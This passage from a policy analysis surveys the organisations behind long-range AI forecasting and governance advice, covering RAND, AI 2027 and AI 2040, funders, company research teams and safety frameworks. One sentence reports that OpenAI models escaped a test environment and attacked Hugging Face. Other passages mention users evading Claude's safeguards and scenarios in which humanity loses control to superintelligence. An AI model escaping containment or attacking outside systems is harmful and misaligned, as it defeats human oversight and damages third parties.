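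RAND also had enormous influence without democratic oversight. Its theories gave little guidance on accidents. Wallsten cites Eric Schlosser's finding that engineers made nuclear weapons safer mostly by improvising and learning from near misses.

Growth brought other problems. RAND grew from 225 employees and a $3.5 million budget in 1948 to 1,100 employees and more than $20 million in 1962, according to a study cited in Roberto's *The Decline of Creativity in Innovative Organizations* (2015). The study's co-authors included Andrew Marshall, who worked at RAND before he ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, and James March. Lee (2015) quotes March's explanation that success brings confidence and growth, which tend to reduce an organisation's creativity. According to Wallsten, RAND's work later suffered from the pressures of federal funding, staff moving back and forth between RAND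 and government, and weaker ties to universities.

Wallsten wants a new institute modeled partly on RAND, but also explains where the comparison with AI fails. RAND's strategists mostly studied two powers that could roughly observe each other's weapons, and the game theory of the 1950s could handle little more than two players. AI involves dozens of governments, thousands of companies and anyone who can download a model. It also has no measurable threshold like the enrichment level uranium must reach before it can fuel a bomb, and the same model can help design a medicine or a poison.

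RAND's main client, the US Air Force, owned the bombers that RAND studied and gave its analysts secret information about them. Most AI institutes today study private companies that have no duty to share information with them.

### AI 2027 and its record

Daniel Kokotajlo, who previously worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, runs the AI Futures Project. It published its first major scenario, AI 2027, in April 2025. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain automates its programming and then its research, and reaches superintelligence in 2027. In one ending the companies keep racing and humanity loses control, and in the other they slow down.

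Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, they tested the draft by running more than a dozen tabletop exercises, in which 8 to 14 people spend four hours acting out what happens after an American company builds a superhuman programmer and China steals a copy. Hundreds of people also reviewed the text, and the project offered $100 to anyone who found an error and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

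Lifland and Kokotajlo scored the predictions for 2025 in February 2026, and the AI Futures Project updated the scores in August.

| Subject | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
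| Leading US company's advantage over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Chinese models' distance behind the best US ones in mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
| China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

The estimate of progress rose from 65% of the scenario's pace to between 70% and 90% in August. The two figures are hard to compare because the second evaluation dropped some older predictions, including the missed software score. Individual measures can also move quickly. One of the graders noted in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that company valuations had gone from 44% of the predicted pace to roughly on trend within a few months.

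In their November forecasts, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's study that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. That would put the effect of AI on research five months ahead of the timeline in AI 2027. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

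METR had far better access than most institutes. It studied Anthropic for 11 weeks, saw internal data and interviewed employees. But a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), notes that the public version omits the evidence for one of METR's main conclusions, that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. The forecast therefore depends partly on evidence that most readers cannot check.

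FutureSearch, an outside forecasting company that studied AI 2027's models before publication, disagreed with its timeline from the start. It expected superhuman programmers to take longer because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, one of its forecasters wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality. FutureSearch also notes that the AI 2027 team moved towards the company's slower forecast during 2025 and back again in early 2026.

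The project is weakest on politics. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario and found that the technical predictions held up while most of the political and cultural ones did not. AI 2027's mistake about China fits this pattern. For a commissioner, such a scenario is therefore a more reliable guide to what AI may be able to do than to how governments will react.

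### AI 2040 and its critics

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a recommendation in the form of a scenario. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say that it took most of their time for a year. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040, ten years after companies would otherwise have built it. *AI 2040* argues that most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed and plausible story in which they succeed. The project wrote the scenario to test its own proposal in this way.

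The deal requires companies to publish their AI research, which lets dozens of others catch up. It also relies on each country's threat to destroy the other's data centres if the other cheats, so American data centres move to Mongolia and Chinese ones to Canada.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* uses the plan's own numbers to show how the plan could make a disaster worse. Under the plan, software progress pauses in about 2030, but computing power keeps growing, about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make runaway AI self-improvement about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, after two tenfold increases, self-improvement would be 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast, and a year's progress could take two weeks. By 2040, it would be about 600 times as fast, and the same progress could take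 less than a day.

The threat may not work either. In nuclear deterrence, each country avoids attacking the other's cities because it fears retaliation. Similarly, China might not attack American data centres even if America cheated, for fear of losing its own, which would defeat the purpose of the deal. Forethought leans towards freezing the growth of computing power first, because a government can lift a freeze later but would struggle to demolish data centres that companies already depend on. It still considers the plan's basic logic sound.

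Other critics reject the whole approach. Zvi reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the loudest objection was that superintelligence is not coming soon, so there is no reason to accept the downsides of a delay. The policy researcher Séb Krier complained that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that he seriously misrepresented the plan.

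The scenarios have reached people in power. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. Neither fact shows that the work changed a decision. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right policy even if the audience will probably not listen. That position is reasonable for an independent institute, but a ministry that pays for advice will usually also need options it could adopt next year.

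### LawAI's survey of existing powers

Legal analysts can often look ahead without predicting what AI will be able to do. While President Biden's executive order on AI was still in force, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) surveyed the powers that the US government already had over frontier AI. It asked which laws could help officials track or license AI hardware, model training and model releases. It concluded that a complete licensing system would need new legislation. It also ranked eleven groups of powers by their likely usefulness.

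The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president demand information from companies for national defence, and Biden's executive order used it to make AI developers report their safety tests. The act also protects companies from antitrust lawsuits when they cooperate under an agreement that the president has approved. Rival developers could use such an agreement to share safety information or slow down training together. In theory, the president could also reserve scarce AI chips for companies that meet safety requirements, but the research institute LawAI considered this unlikely because no president had used the power to allocate goods since the Cold War.

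In its survey, LawAI judged that officials would probably find new uses for export controls in the near future. The Commerce Department did so in June 2026, when it used them to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. LawAI had also noted that these controls generally do not cover freely available software, so they would do little against a dangerous open model.

Other parts of the survey are out of date, since Biden's order and *Chevron* deference no longer apply. LawAI declined to estimate how any particular use would fare in court, because that would depend on the details. Officials can use the survey to find possible powers, but still need a lawyer to check each one against current law.

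LawAI's report on insurance for losses caused by AI agents recommends strict liability for some kinds of AI harm, compulsory insurance for certain uses, and larger punitive damages for catastrophic risks that no insurer could cover. A ministry could start with these options and spend its own money finding out how often agents fail, since LawAI has no special means of knowing that.

### Data and policy analysis at CSET, GovAI and RAND

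Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in 2019. One of its early projects mapped the supply chain for advanced computer chips. In January 2021 its analysts showed that a few companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands dominated production of the most important chipmaking machines, which gave those countries' governments leverage over China. Saif Khan, one of the analysts, later joined the White House National Security Council staff. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

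This research stayed useful because chip factories take years to build. An institute without access to the newest AI models could therefore produce findings that remained accurate long enough for a government to act on them.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which left Oxford in 2021, has done more work on rules for developers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which Markus Anderljung of GovAI wrote with many co-authors, proposed risk assessments and continuing reports to regulators. Similar requirements took effect in California in January 2026, but many other people were proposing such rules, so the paper's influence is hard to judge. Several of its co-authors worked for AI companies, so they had recent technical knowledge but also a personal stake in the rules.

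RAND now also works on AI. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defined five security levels, from protection against amateur hackers to protection against the most capable states. AI 2027 used this scale to predict that its fictional company would reach level 3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic deserved that rating, since neither was yet secure against AI agents. People who disagree about security can use RAND's scale to argue over a precise claim, much as nuclear strategists used the concept of second-strike capability.

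### Who pays

Coefficient Giving's share of funding is easier to work out for one institute than for the whole field. *Our funding* lists every donation of at least $70,000 to Epoch AI, which collects data on AI trends. Coefficient's grants from June 2022 to October 2026 total about $47.8 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety donor, gave $451,000 that month, about a fiftieth as much, so Epoch could replace its funding far more easily than Coefficient's.

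Coefficient also gave CSET its founding grant of $55 million over five years. In 2023 it gave RAND more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND depends on Coefficient much less than Epoch does, because most of RAND's revenue comes from the US government.

Smaller institutes often have money for only a year or two. AI Futures Project (2025) reported $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors, which covered most of what it needed until the end of 2026. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) set a basic budget of $4.1 million for 2026, enough for about 13 staff, and calculated Forethought's funding gap only up to June 2027. Both institutes study events many years further ahead. A commissioner who wants a study updated in 2031 should pay for the update now.

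More money may be coming. EA Funds, which is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and starting a Transformative AI Fund, is betting that donors will soon offer more than existing organisations can use. Watney also expects a shortage of capable people before a shortage of money.

Companies pay for policy work too. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* mentions the American Edge Project, a group that has received money from Meta, in its account of the industry's campaign for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Company money can put pressure on a research institute. Google, its former chairman Eric Schmidt and his family foundation had given the think tank New America more than $21 million. In 2017 Barry Lynn, who led New America's team studying monopolies, praised a large European fine against Google, and New America removed his whole team within weeks. Its president denied that Google had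 asked for this and blamed Lynn's conduct towards colleagues.

US tax law limits how much charities can lobby. Many choose a fixed scale, under which a charity that spends $4 million a year can spend up to $350,000 of it on lobbying. Even the largest charities on this scale can spend no more than $1 million, a small fraction of what Meta spends on federal lobbying. The limits restrict campaigning for a bill much more than research, because they cover only attempts to influence legislation. They do not cover advice to an agency about its regulations, testimony that a committee requests in writing, or a study that takes a side on a bill but presents the facts fairly enough for readers to judge for themselves.

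### Whether funders steer the agenda

In autumn 2023, Politico reported on Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington. Critics told the site that the money was drawing attention away from present harms such as discrimination and toward possible AI catastrophes. They also feared that licensing rules would protect the leading AI companies from competition. Open Philanthropy had ties to one of these companies, Anthropic. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company. Politico also reported that RAND helped draft Biden's AI order in the same year it received the $15 million.

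These connections do not show that a donor changed anyone's findings, and one important result points the other way. In January 2024 RAND published an experiment in which teams planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with an AI model as well. It found no significant difference in how workable their plans were. A funder that worried about AI and biological weapons had little reason to want that answer. (The result applies only to the models of 2023.)

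There is better evidence that funders influence which subjects people study. In his essay, Watney lists institutions he would like to see, including independent auditors and a board to investigate AI accidents, and invites people who could build them to apply. He also approvingly quotes Winter and Bullock's argument for building government capacity. A funder that can choose researchers who already agree with it does not need to edit their reports. Researchers who disagree may never get the money to start, so an outsider looking for suppressed findings would miss this influence.

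Defenders can reply that somebody has to pay, and that companies and governments have interests of their own. Watney says he wants think tanks across the political spectrum and suggests funding rival organisations to pursue the same goal in different ways. Institutes in this field also criticise one another in public, as Forethought did with AI 2040. But both sides of that argument think superintelligence may come soon and could be catastrophic, so their disagreement is weak evidence that the field gives a fair hearing to people who doubt this.

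### Policy fellowships

A policy fellowship places an expert in a legislator's office or government agency, usually for a year or two and often with outside funding. American scientific societies have sent fellows to Congress since 1973. The AI Futures Project recommends two newer programmes, the Horizon Fellowship and RAND's Technology and Security Policy Fellowship.

Fellows fill a gap in Congress, where committees have lost many staff. They can explain a technical point on the day a bill changes, while a report might take months. An institute's ideas can also influence decisions through its fellows, who may help write the text that legislators vote on. Watney writes that "Personnel is policy", and critics object to fellowships for that reason.

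Politico reported in 2023 that the Horizon Institute was using money from Open Philanthropy to pay fellows in congressional offices that worked on AI rules. Horizon says that it does not direct their work. But fellows may hope for later jobs at institutes that Open Philanthropy also funds, which would give them a reason to avoid offending the donor. Senior people also move between institutes and government. Jason Matheny was the first director of CSET, then worked in the Biden White House, and then became head of RAND.

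An office that accepts a fellow can reduce the conflict of interest by publishing who pays the fellow's salary and having permanent staff handle any decision that affects the donor. It could also take fellows from several programmes with different funders.

### Checks for a reader

A reader can begin with the list of donors. Epoch's is a good model because it gives the donor, date and amount of each large gift. But the Quincy Institute, itself a think tank, found in 2025 that more than a third of 50 leading American think tanks disclosed none of their donors. If one donor provides more than half of an institute's money, it is worth getting a second opinion from an institute that does not depend on that donor.

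The institute should also have scored its old forecasts and published the mistakes. The AI Futures Project does this better than most. Its forecasters grade their own predictions, so it helps to compare their scores with an outsider's. *AI 2027 Tracker*, by someone with no connection to the project, gives each prediction its own page with evidence for and against it. The reader should also check whether a new evaluation leaves out predictions that an earlier one marked as failures.

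Published dissent is another good sign. AI 2027's website credits the outside forecasters and links to a different version of the story by one of its reviewers. RAND's Vietnam work shows the danger of hiding disagreement, since a client who heard only Gouré would not have known that a colleague drew the opposite conclusion from the same interviews. A commissioner can require the final report to include any serious objection from a team member.

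The hardest check is to find a recommendation or result that the main donor would dislike, which requires knowing what the donor believes as well as what it owns. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was an early investor in Anthropic, so AI 2040's call to slow AI companies down could cost him money. But he has publicly supported a pause in AI development since 2023, so the recommendation probably pleased him. For an institute whose donors worry about AI, a better test is whether it publishes evidence that a danger is smaller than feared, as RAND did with its result on biological attacks. For an institute that depends on funding from AI companies, the equivalent would be supporting a rule that those companies are lobbying against.

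## AI companies and industry bodies

The companies that build frontier AI usually know what a new model can do before any government or university does. They also have the most to gain or lose from how others interpret the evidence. They can use a finding that AI is safe to resist regulation, and a finding that it is very powerful to attract customers and investors. Either finding may be true, so a commissioner needs a way to get the companies' facts without relying on their interpretation.

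Some companies have research units that study AI's effects on society. Most leading developers also publish safety frameworks, which are policies on when they will add safeguards or hold back a model. Trade associations represent groups of companies, and standards bodies bring company engineers together with other experts to write technical specifications.

### What a company knows and stands to gain

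Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, had data on their own employer that no outside economist could have collected. By August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees, and the company was hiring for a smaller share of junior technical posts. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. This last finding could help a ministry studying who should pay for agents' mistakes, because it suggests that the people in charge of agents can't check everything the agents do. But Anthropic is an unusual workplace, and it sells these agents.

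Anthropic also now has public shareholders. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's Nasdaq debut opens its books to public scrutiny*, reports that the shares closed 17% above their offer price on the first day of trading in November, after a sale that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, a study that moved the share price by 1% would change the company's value by about $15 billion. Listing also brings some discipline, because listed companies must publish audited accounts and investors can sue if executives mislead them. Four senators have proposed requiring listed companies to disclose AI risks.

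The pressure can affect a single phrase. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote in a public report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Neither version is false, but someone who read only the public one would think the company was more certain than it was.

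### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic launched an in-house research body, the Anthropic Institute, in March 2026 by merging its Frontier Red Team, which looks for the limits of what its models can do, with its Societal Impacts and Economic Research teams. The institute had around 30 people at launch, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who helped design the regulatory markets proposal, heads the institute.

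Early recruits included the neuroscientist Matt Botvinick, to lead work on AI and the rule of law, and the economist Anton Korinek, to study how transformative AI could change economic activity. The Institute also planned to forecast AI progress. A separate Public Policy team lobbies for the company's positions on subjects such as export controls. This separation matters because researchers who report to lobbyists have a reason to avoid awkward results.

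In May, Anthropic (2026) published a research agenda on the spread of AI through the economy, new threats, how people use AI systems, and AI's role in AI research. Several of its questions are about long-range governance. One is what the equivalent of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow would be in a crisis involving AI. Another is whether the law on abandoned ships could guide the treatment of agents that run without human oversight. The agenda also proposes a "fire drill" to test how company leaders, boards and governments would decide what to do if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

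The Institute has already produced some forward-looking work. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* presents a model by Korinek and his colleagues of the US economy in 2030. In the model, if AI raises growth to as much as twice its normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range. If growth is faster than any in economic history, society becomes far richer, but knowledge workers face worse wages and job prospects. Readers can enter their own assumptions about AI and see what the model predicts, so a ministry that doubts the company's expectations can still use the model.

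Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June report, used unpublished internal data and admitted that its most striking figure, an eightfold rise in code per engineer, almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. It also described a future in which AI progress stalls and judged it unlikely, a conclusion that may be right but that investors would also want to hear.

Anthropic says the Institute will influence its decisions and provide evidence to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors. The trust helped develop the agenda, and Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, closes with the trustees' commentary. In principle, this gives the Institute's researchers a more direct way to influence decisions than researchers at almost any university have. Those decisions are about Anthropic, however, so a ministry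 would still need to work out what the findings mean for everyone else.

The Institute's independence is harder to judge. Saunders's *AI Politics 13* credits Anthropic with choosing to publish research on users who regretted letting its model Claude guide personal decisions, and on junior engineers who understood their work less well after using Claude, but adds that publishing bad results is part of Anthropic's brand. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser, as accusing Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. Because Anthropic has built its reputation on warnings about AI, a warning from the Institute is weak evidence of independence. As with a think tank, a result that hurt the funder would be better evidence, such as a finding that Claude was less safe than a rival's model.

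### Letting outsiders study the conversations

In spring 2026 Anthropic let Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford University's Human Information Processing Lab and METR run their own studies of how people use Claude. Each group chose its own questions and analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

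The researchers wrote a question, such as what kind of guidance a person was asking for, and Claude answered it for every conversation. Anthropic's software then grouped the answers into categories. The researchers saw the categories and the percentage of conversations in each, but never read the conversations. Imperial College London audited the privacy protections, and Anthropic released the combined data from each project.

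The Stanford team found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, which affect other people or are hard to undo. Earlier research suggested that people mostly did such work themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. Both results matter for liability, because a court or legislature needs to know how much control users keep when they delegate something important.

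Anthropic's contracts limited its right to review the work to four matters: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. It otherwise had no say in the findings, and the researchers could publish results inconvenient for the company. These are good terms, but the right to review accuracy deserves the most scrutiny, because a company and a researcher can disagree in good faith about what is accurate, and a long argument could delay publication.

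Some results also involved misuse of Claude. Anthropic shared most of these, but altered or removed categories that described how users had evaded its safeguards. This affected fewer than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study, and the company told the researchers what it had changed and why.

A more basic weakness is that Claude both took part in the conversations and classified them, so a blind spot in the model could distort both. Small changes in a question's wording can also produce misleading categories, and nobody can check the categories against the original conversations. Anthropic's staff deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. But the outside groups had to practise on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that contains more casual and creative use, and some questions that worked there failed on the real data. METR found that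 Claude's estimates of how long a task would take correlated with developers' actual times in an earlier study, which offers some reassurance on that one measure.

Anthropic chose the three groups itself. It found the pilot slow and expensive to run and has not decided how far to expand it. A commissioner who wants to use such data in a long study should get a commitment to repeat the same questions each year, because conversations from a single spring can't show a trend.

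### OpenAI's research and readiness teams

OpenAI's record shows how quickly a company can reorganise long-range work. Miles Brundage, who led its AGI Readiness team and advised executives and the board on preparing for AGI, left in October 2024 after more than six years. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that the company's limits on publishing had become too much for him, although he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped to write them. He also wanted to be less biased, and wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI.

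Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that OpenAI said independent research would give Brundage "the opportunity to have an impact on a wider scale". OpenAI offered him money, computing credits and early access to models. He hesitated to accept because the help might compromise his independence or make people doubt it.

OpenAI moved the AGI Readiness team's economists under its new chief economist and spread everyone else among other teams. Some projects went to a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company broke up that team too in early 2026, reassigned its seven employees and made Achiam its chief futurist. Achiam had left by August. An outside partner that had agreed to a five-year project with AGI Readiness would have needed a new contact at least twice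 in two years.

Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. According to eWeek's summary of a *Wired* report, his farewell message described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one colleague also left. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that because it puts AI into the world, it must also take responsibility for the outcomes. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had suppressed research and said that it had expanded its economic work.

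Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that OpenAI's chief economist reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs. In spring 2026 *The New York Times*, citing anonymous sources, reported that Lehane had killed or sidelined several studies, including one on long-run economic forecasting. Saunders quotes Lehane's reply: "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." Saunders accepts that long-run forecasts about such a new technology may be premature. Lehane's preference might be sensible for a company with limited staff, but it would rule out much of what a commissioner of long-range analysis needs. OpenAI does employ part-time economists in residence, who lead their own work and keep their university posts.

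The most serious dispute concerns the Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI president Greg Brockman as saying the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

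OpenAI then denied disbanding the team. It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) accepted this, reported that the only change was the removal of the team's head, and apologised for Engadget's earlier article. TNW kept its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but added the denial and noted that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed that the work had been divided by subject.

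There is a good argument for dividing risk assessment among specialist teams. Specialists who work alongside the engineers can notice a problem early, while a central team may write warnings that nobody acts on. In early August OpenAI also slowed work on its next model after finding that its hacking abilities had reached a critical threshold, so the company could still restrain itself. But a model that is only moderately good at hacking and at biology might be very dangerous when it combines the two, and someone has to look for such combinations. Anyone who relies on OpenAI's assessments should ask who is responsible for assessing combined risks, and who keeps the old forecasts when a team's leader moves on.

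### Safety frameworks as forward plans

A safety framework is the closest thing most companies have to a public plan for future models. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the usual form, in which a company commits to having specified protections in place if a model gains a specified dangerous ability, and to delaying the model if they are not ready. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can guide an amateur through building a biological weapon until the company can block such requests and protect the model weights from theft.

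This form suits long-range work because it doesn't depend on knowing when the ability will arrive. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Twenty months later, in May 2025, it applied its third level of protection to Claude Opus 4 because the company could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help with biological weapons.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The earlier version had committed the company to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. The new version dropped that unilateral promise and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also added a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

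The company gave several reasons. Tests of dangerous abilities had often produced unclear results, so it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic had hoped that voluntary policies would lead to safety rules, but the federal government had become less interested in such rules. Some of the strongest protections, such as security against the most capable states, were probably beyond any single company. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, also told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors continued.

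That last argument has some force, since a careful company that stops may hand the lead to a careless one. But the old promise was valuable to outsiders because it bound the company even when keeping it was against its interests. A government that had planned on Anthropic pausing at a certain point would now have to change its plan. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI later reported slowing some training to improve safety. Companies may therefore hold back without a fixed promise, but it is harder for outsiders to predict when they will.

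In May 2026 the outside reviewer METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought too small and badly framed to be very informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An if-then plan works only if someone can tell when its condition has been met, and Anthropic has a financial reason to decide that it hasn't been.

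### How outsiders have graded company promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises the companies had made to the Biden administration, starting in 2023. They turned the promises into a detailed rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had met it. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

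A zero means that the team found no public evidence, so a company may have had good security that it did not describe. The study therefore measures disclosure better than it measures safety. For a commissioner, this difference matters less than it seems, because it is hard to plan around a promise that no outsider can check.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins and colleagues (2025) sorted the framework's statements by whether they demanded, encouraged, discouraged or allowed an action, and compared the risks it covered with a large catalogue kept at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They found that the framework calls for testing of only a small minority of those risks. They also found that it lets the chief executive approve the release of systems with more dangerous abilities than it normally permits. Such an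 exception could matter a great deal, because the framework defines severe harm as more than 1,000 deaths or $100 billion of damage.

Studying the text of a company's policy shows what the company may do under its own rules, but not what it does. OpenAI slowed its model in August 2026 even though its chief executive had wide discretion. A company could also publish a strict policy and ignore it. Studying the text is most useful before an emergency because it shows who can waive a safeguard.

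The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, based on public documents and a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI far more capable than today's.

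The grades depend on the experts' views as well as the evidence, and the publisher has a position on the companies it assesses. These companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, so it is fair to ask how they plan to control it, though a reader who thinks it is decades away may not care that a company lacks a plan. A commissioner can use the index's underlying evidence without accepting its grades.

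### Three kinds of joint body

The Frontier Model Forum represents the largest developers and focuses on severe risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and its members also include charities, universities and media organisations.

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC run a joint committee on AI. Its work has legal weight because a company that follows an official European standard will be presumed to meet the matching requirement of the AI Act. National standards bodies choose the experts who attend, most of whom rely on an employer to pay for their time. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, reported in 2025 that 55% of the 143 members it identified came from companies or consultancies.

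| | Frontier Model Forum | Partnership on AI | European AI standards committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from 2023, Amazon and Meta from 2024 | More than 100 organisations, many of them non-profits | Experts sent by national standards bodies |
| Funding | Member companies | Companies and charitable foundations | Mostly the experts' employers |
| Pace | Took 20 months from its launch to a formal agreement on sharing information about threats | Published guidance on large models within a year of ChatGPT's release | Missed an April 2025 deadline that the European Commission had set two years earlier |
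| Work beyond current models | Reports on danger thresholds, and research grants from a fund of just over $10 million | Guidance that includes a category for models well beyond the existing frontier | Very little, since the Commission asked for standards on high-risk uses such as hiring software |

The Forum has the best access to non-public information. Under its March 2025 agreement, members can tell one another about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities that they would never publish. Outsiders see little of this, so a ministry might do better to ask for a confidential briefing than to wait for a report.

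In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the law's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, partly because the European committee had not finished the standards. Standards are slow to write because many countries and industries have to agree on them, and they can stay in use for decades. They therefore suit stable matters, such as how a company should keep records of an AI agent's actions, better than tests for one generation of models.

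None of these bodies is a campaign group, though their members may fund one. Gizmodo reports that Brockman is one of the largest backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most AI safety regulation. A company can therefore sit on a technical committee while one of its leaders funds efforts to defeat laws that the committee's work might support.

### Whether consensus weakens findings

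Critics of joint bodies usually complain that members agree only on what offends none of them. Standards organisations define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, so one determined group can hold up a text. If each of six members independently had a 20% chance of blocking a critical finding, the chance that nobody blocked it would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Real members don't decide independently, and a finding that would cost all six money has almost no chance, though one that harms only one company may survive.

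The evidence partly supports the complaint. The digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI in 2020, saying it had not seen the Partnership change its corporate members' attitudes. The Frontier Model Forum's reports describe practices its members share but do not identify which member follows them worst. Readers have to learn that from outsiders such as Wang and colleagues.

But a mixed body can reach a blunt conclusion. In 2019 the Partnership published a report on software that American courts used to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime. The report found serious faults in these tools and concluded that they were not ready to support decisions to keep people in jail. The Partnership said that the text did not represent every member's views, which allowed the report to be direct. It also helped that the largest corporate members did not depend on selling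 such software.

Consensus therefore seems to weaken findings mostly when they concern the members' own products and profits. Consensus may do little harm to findings about shared threats, such as criminals who steal models, because every company wants the truth about them. A commissioner can ask a joint body for technical definitions and threat reports, and ask someone else whether its members behave well. Letting individual members publish a dissent also helps, since readers can learn a lot from what one company refused to accept.

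### Making company analysis usable

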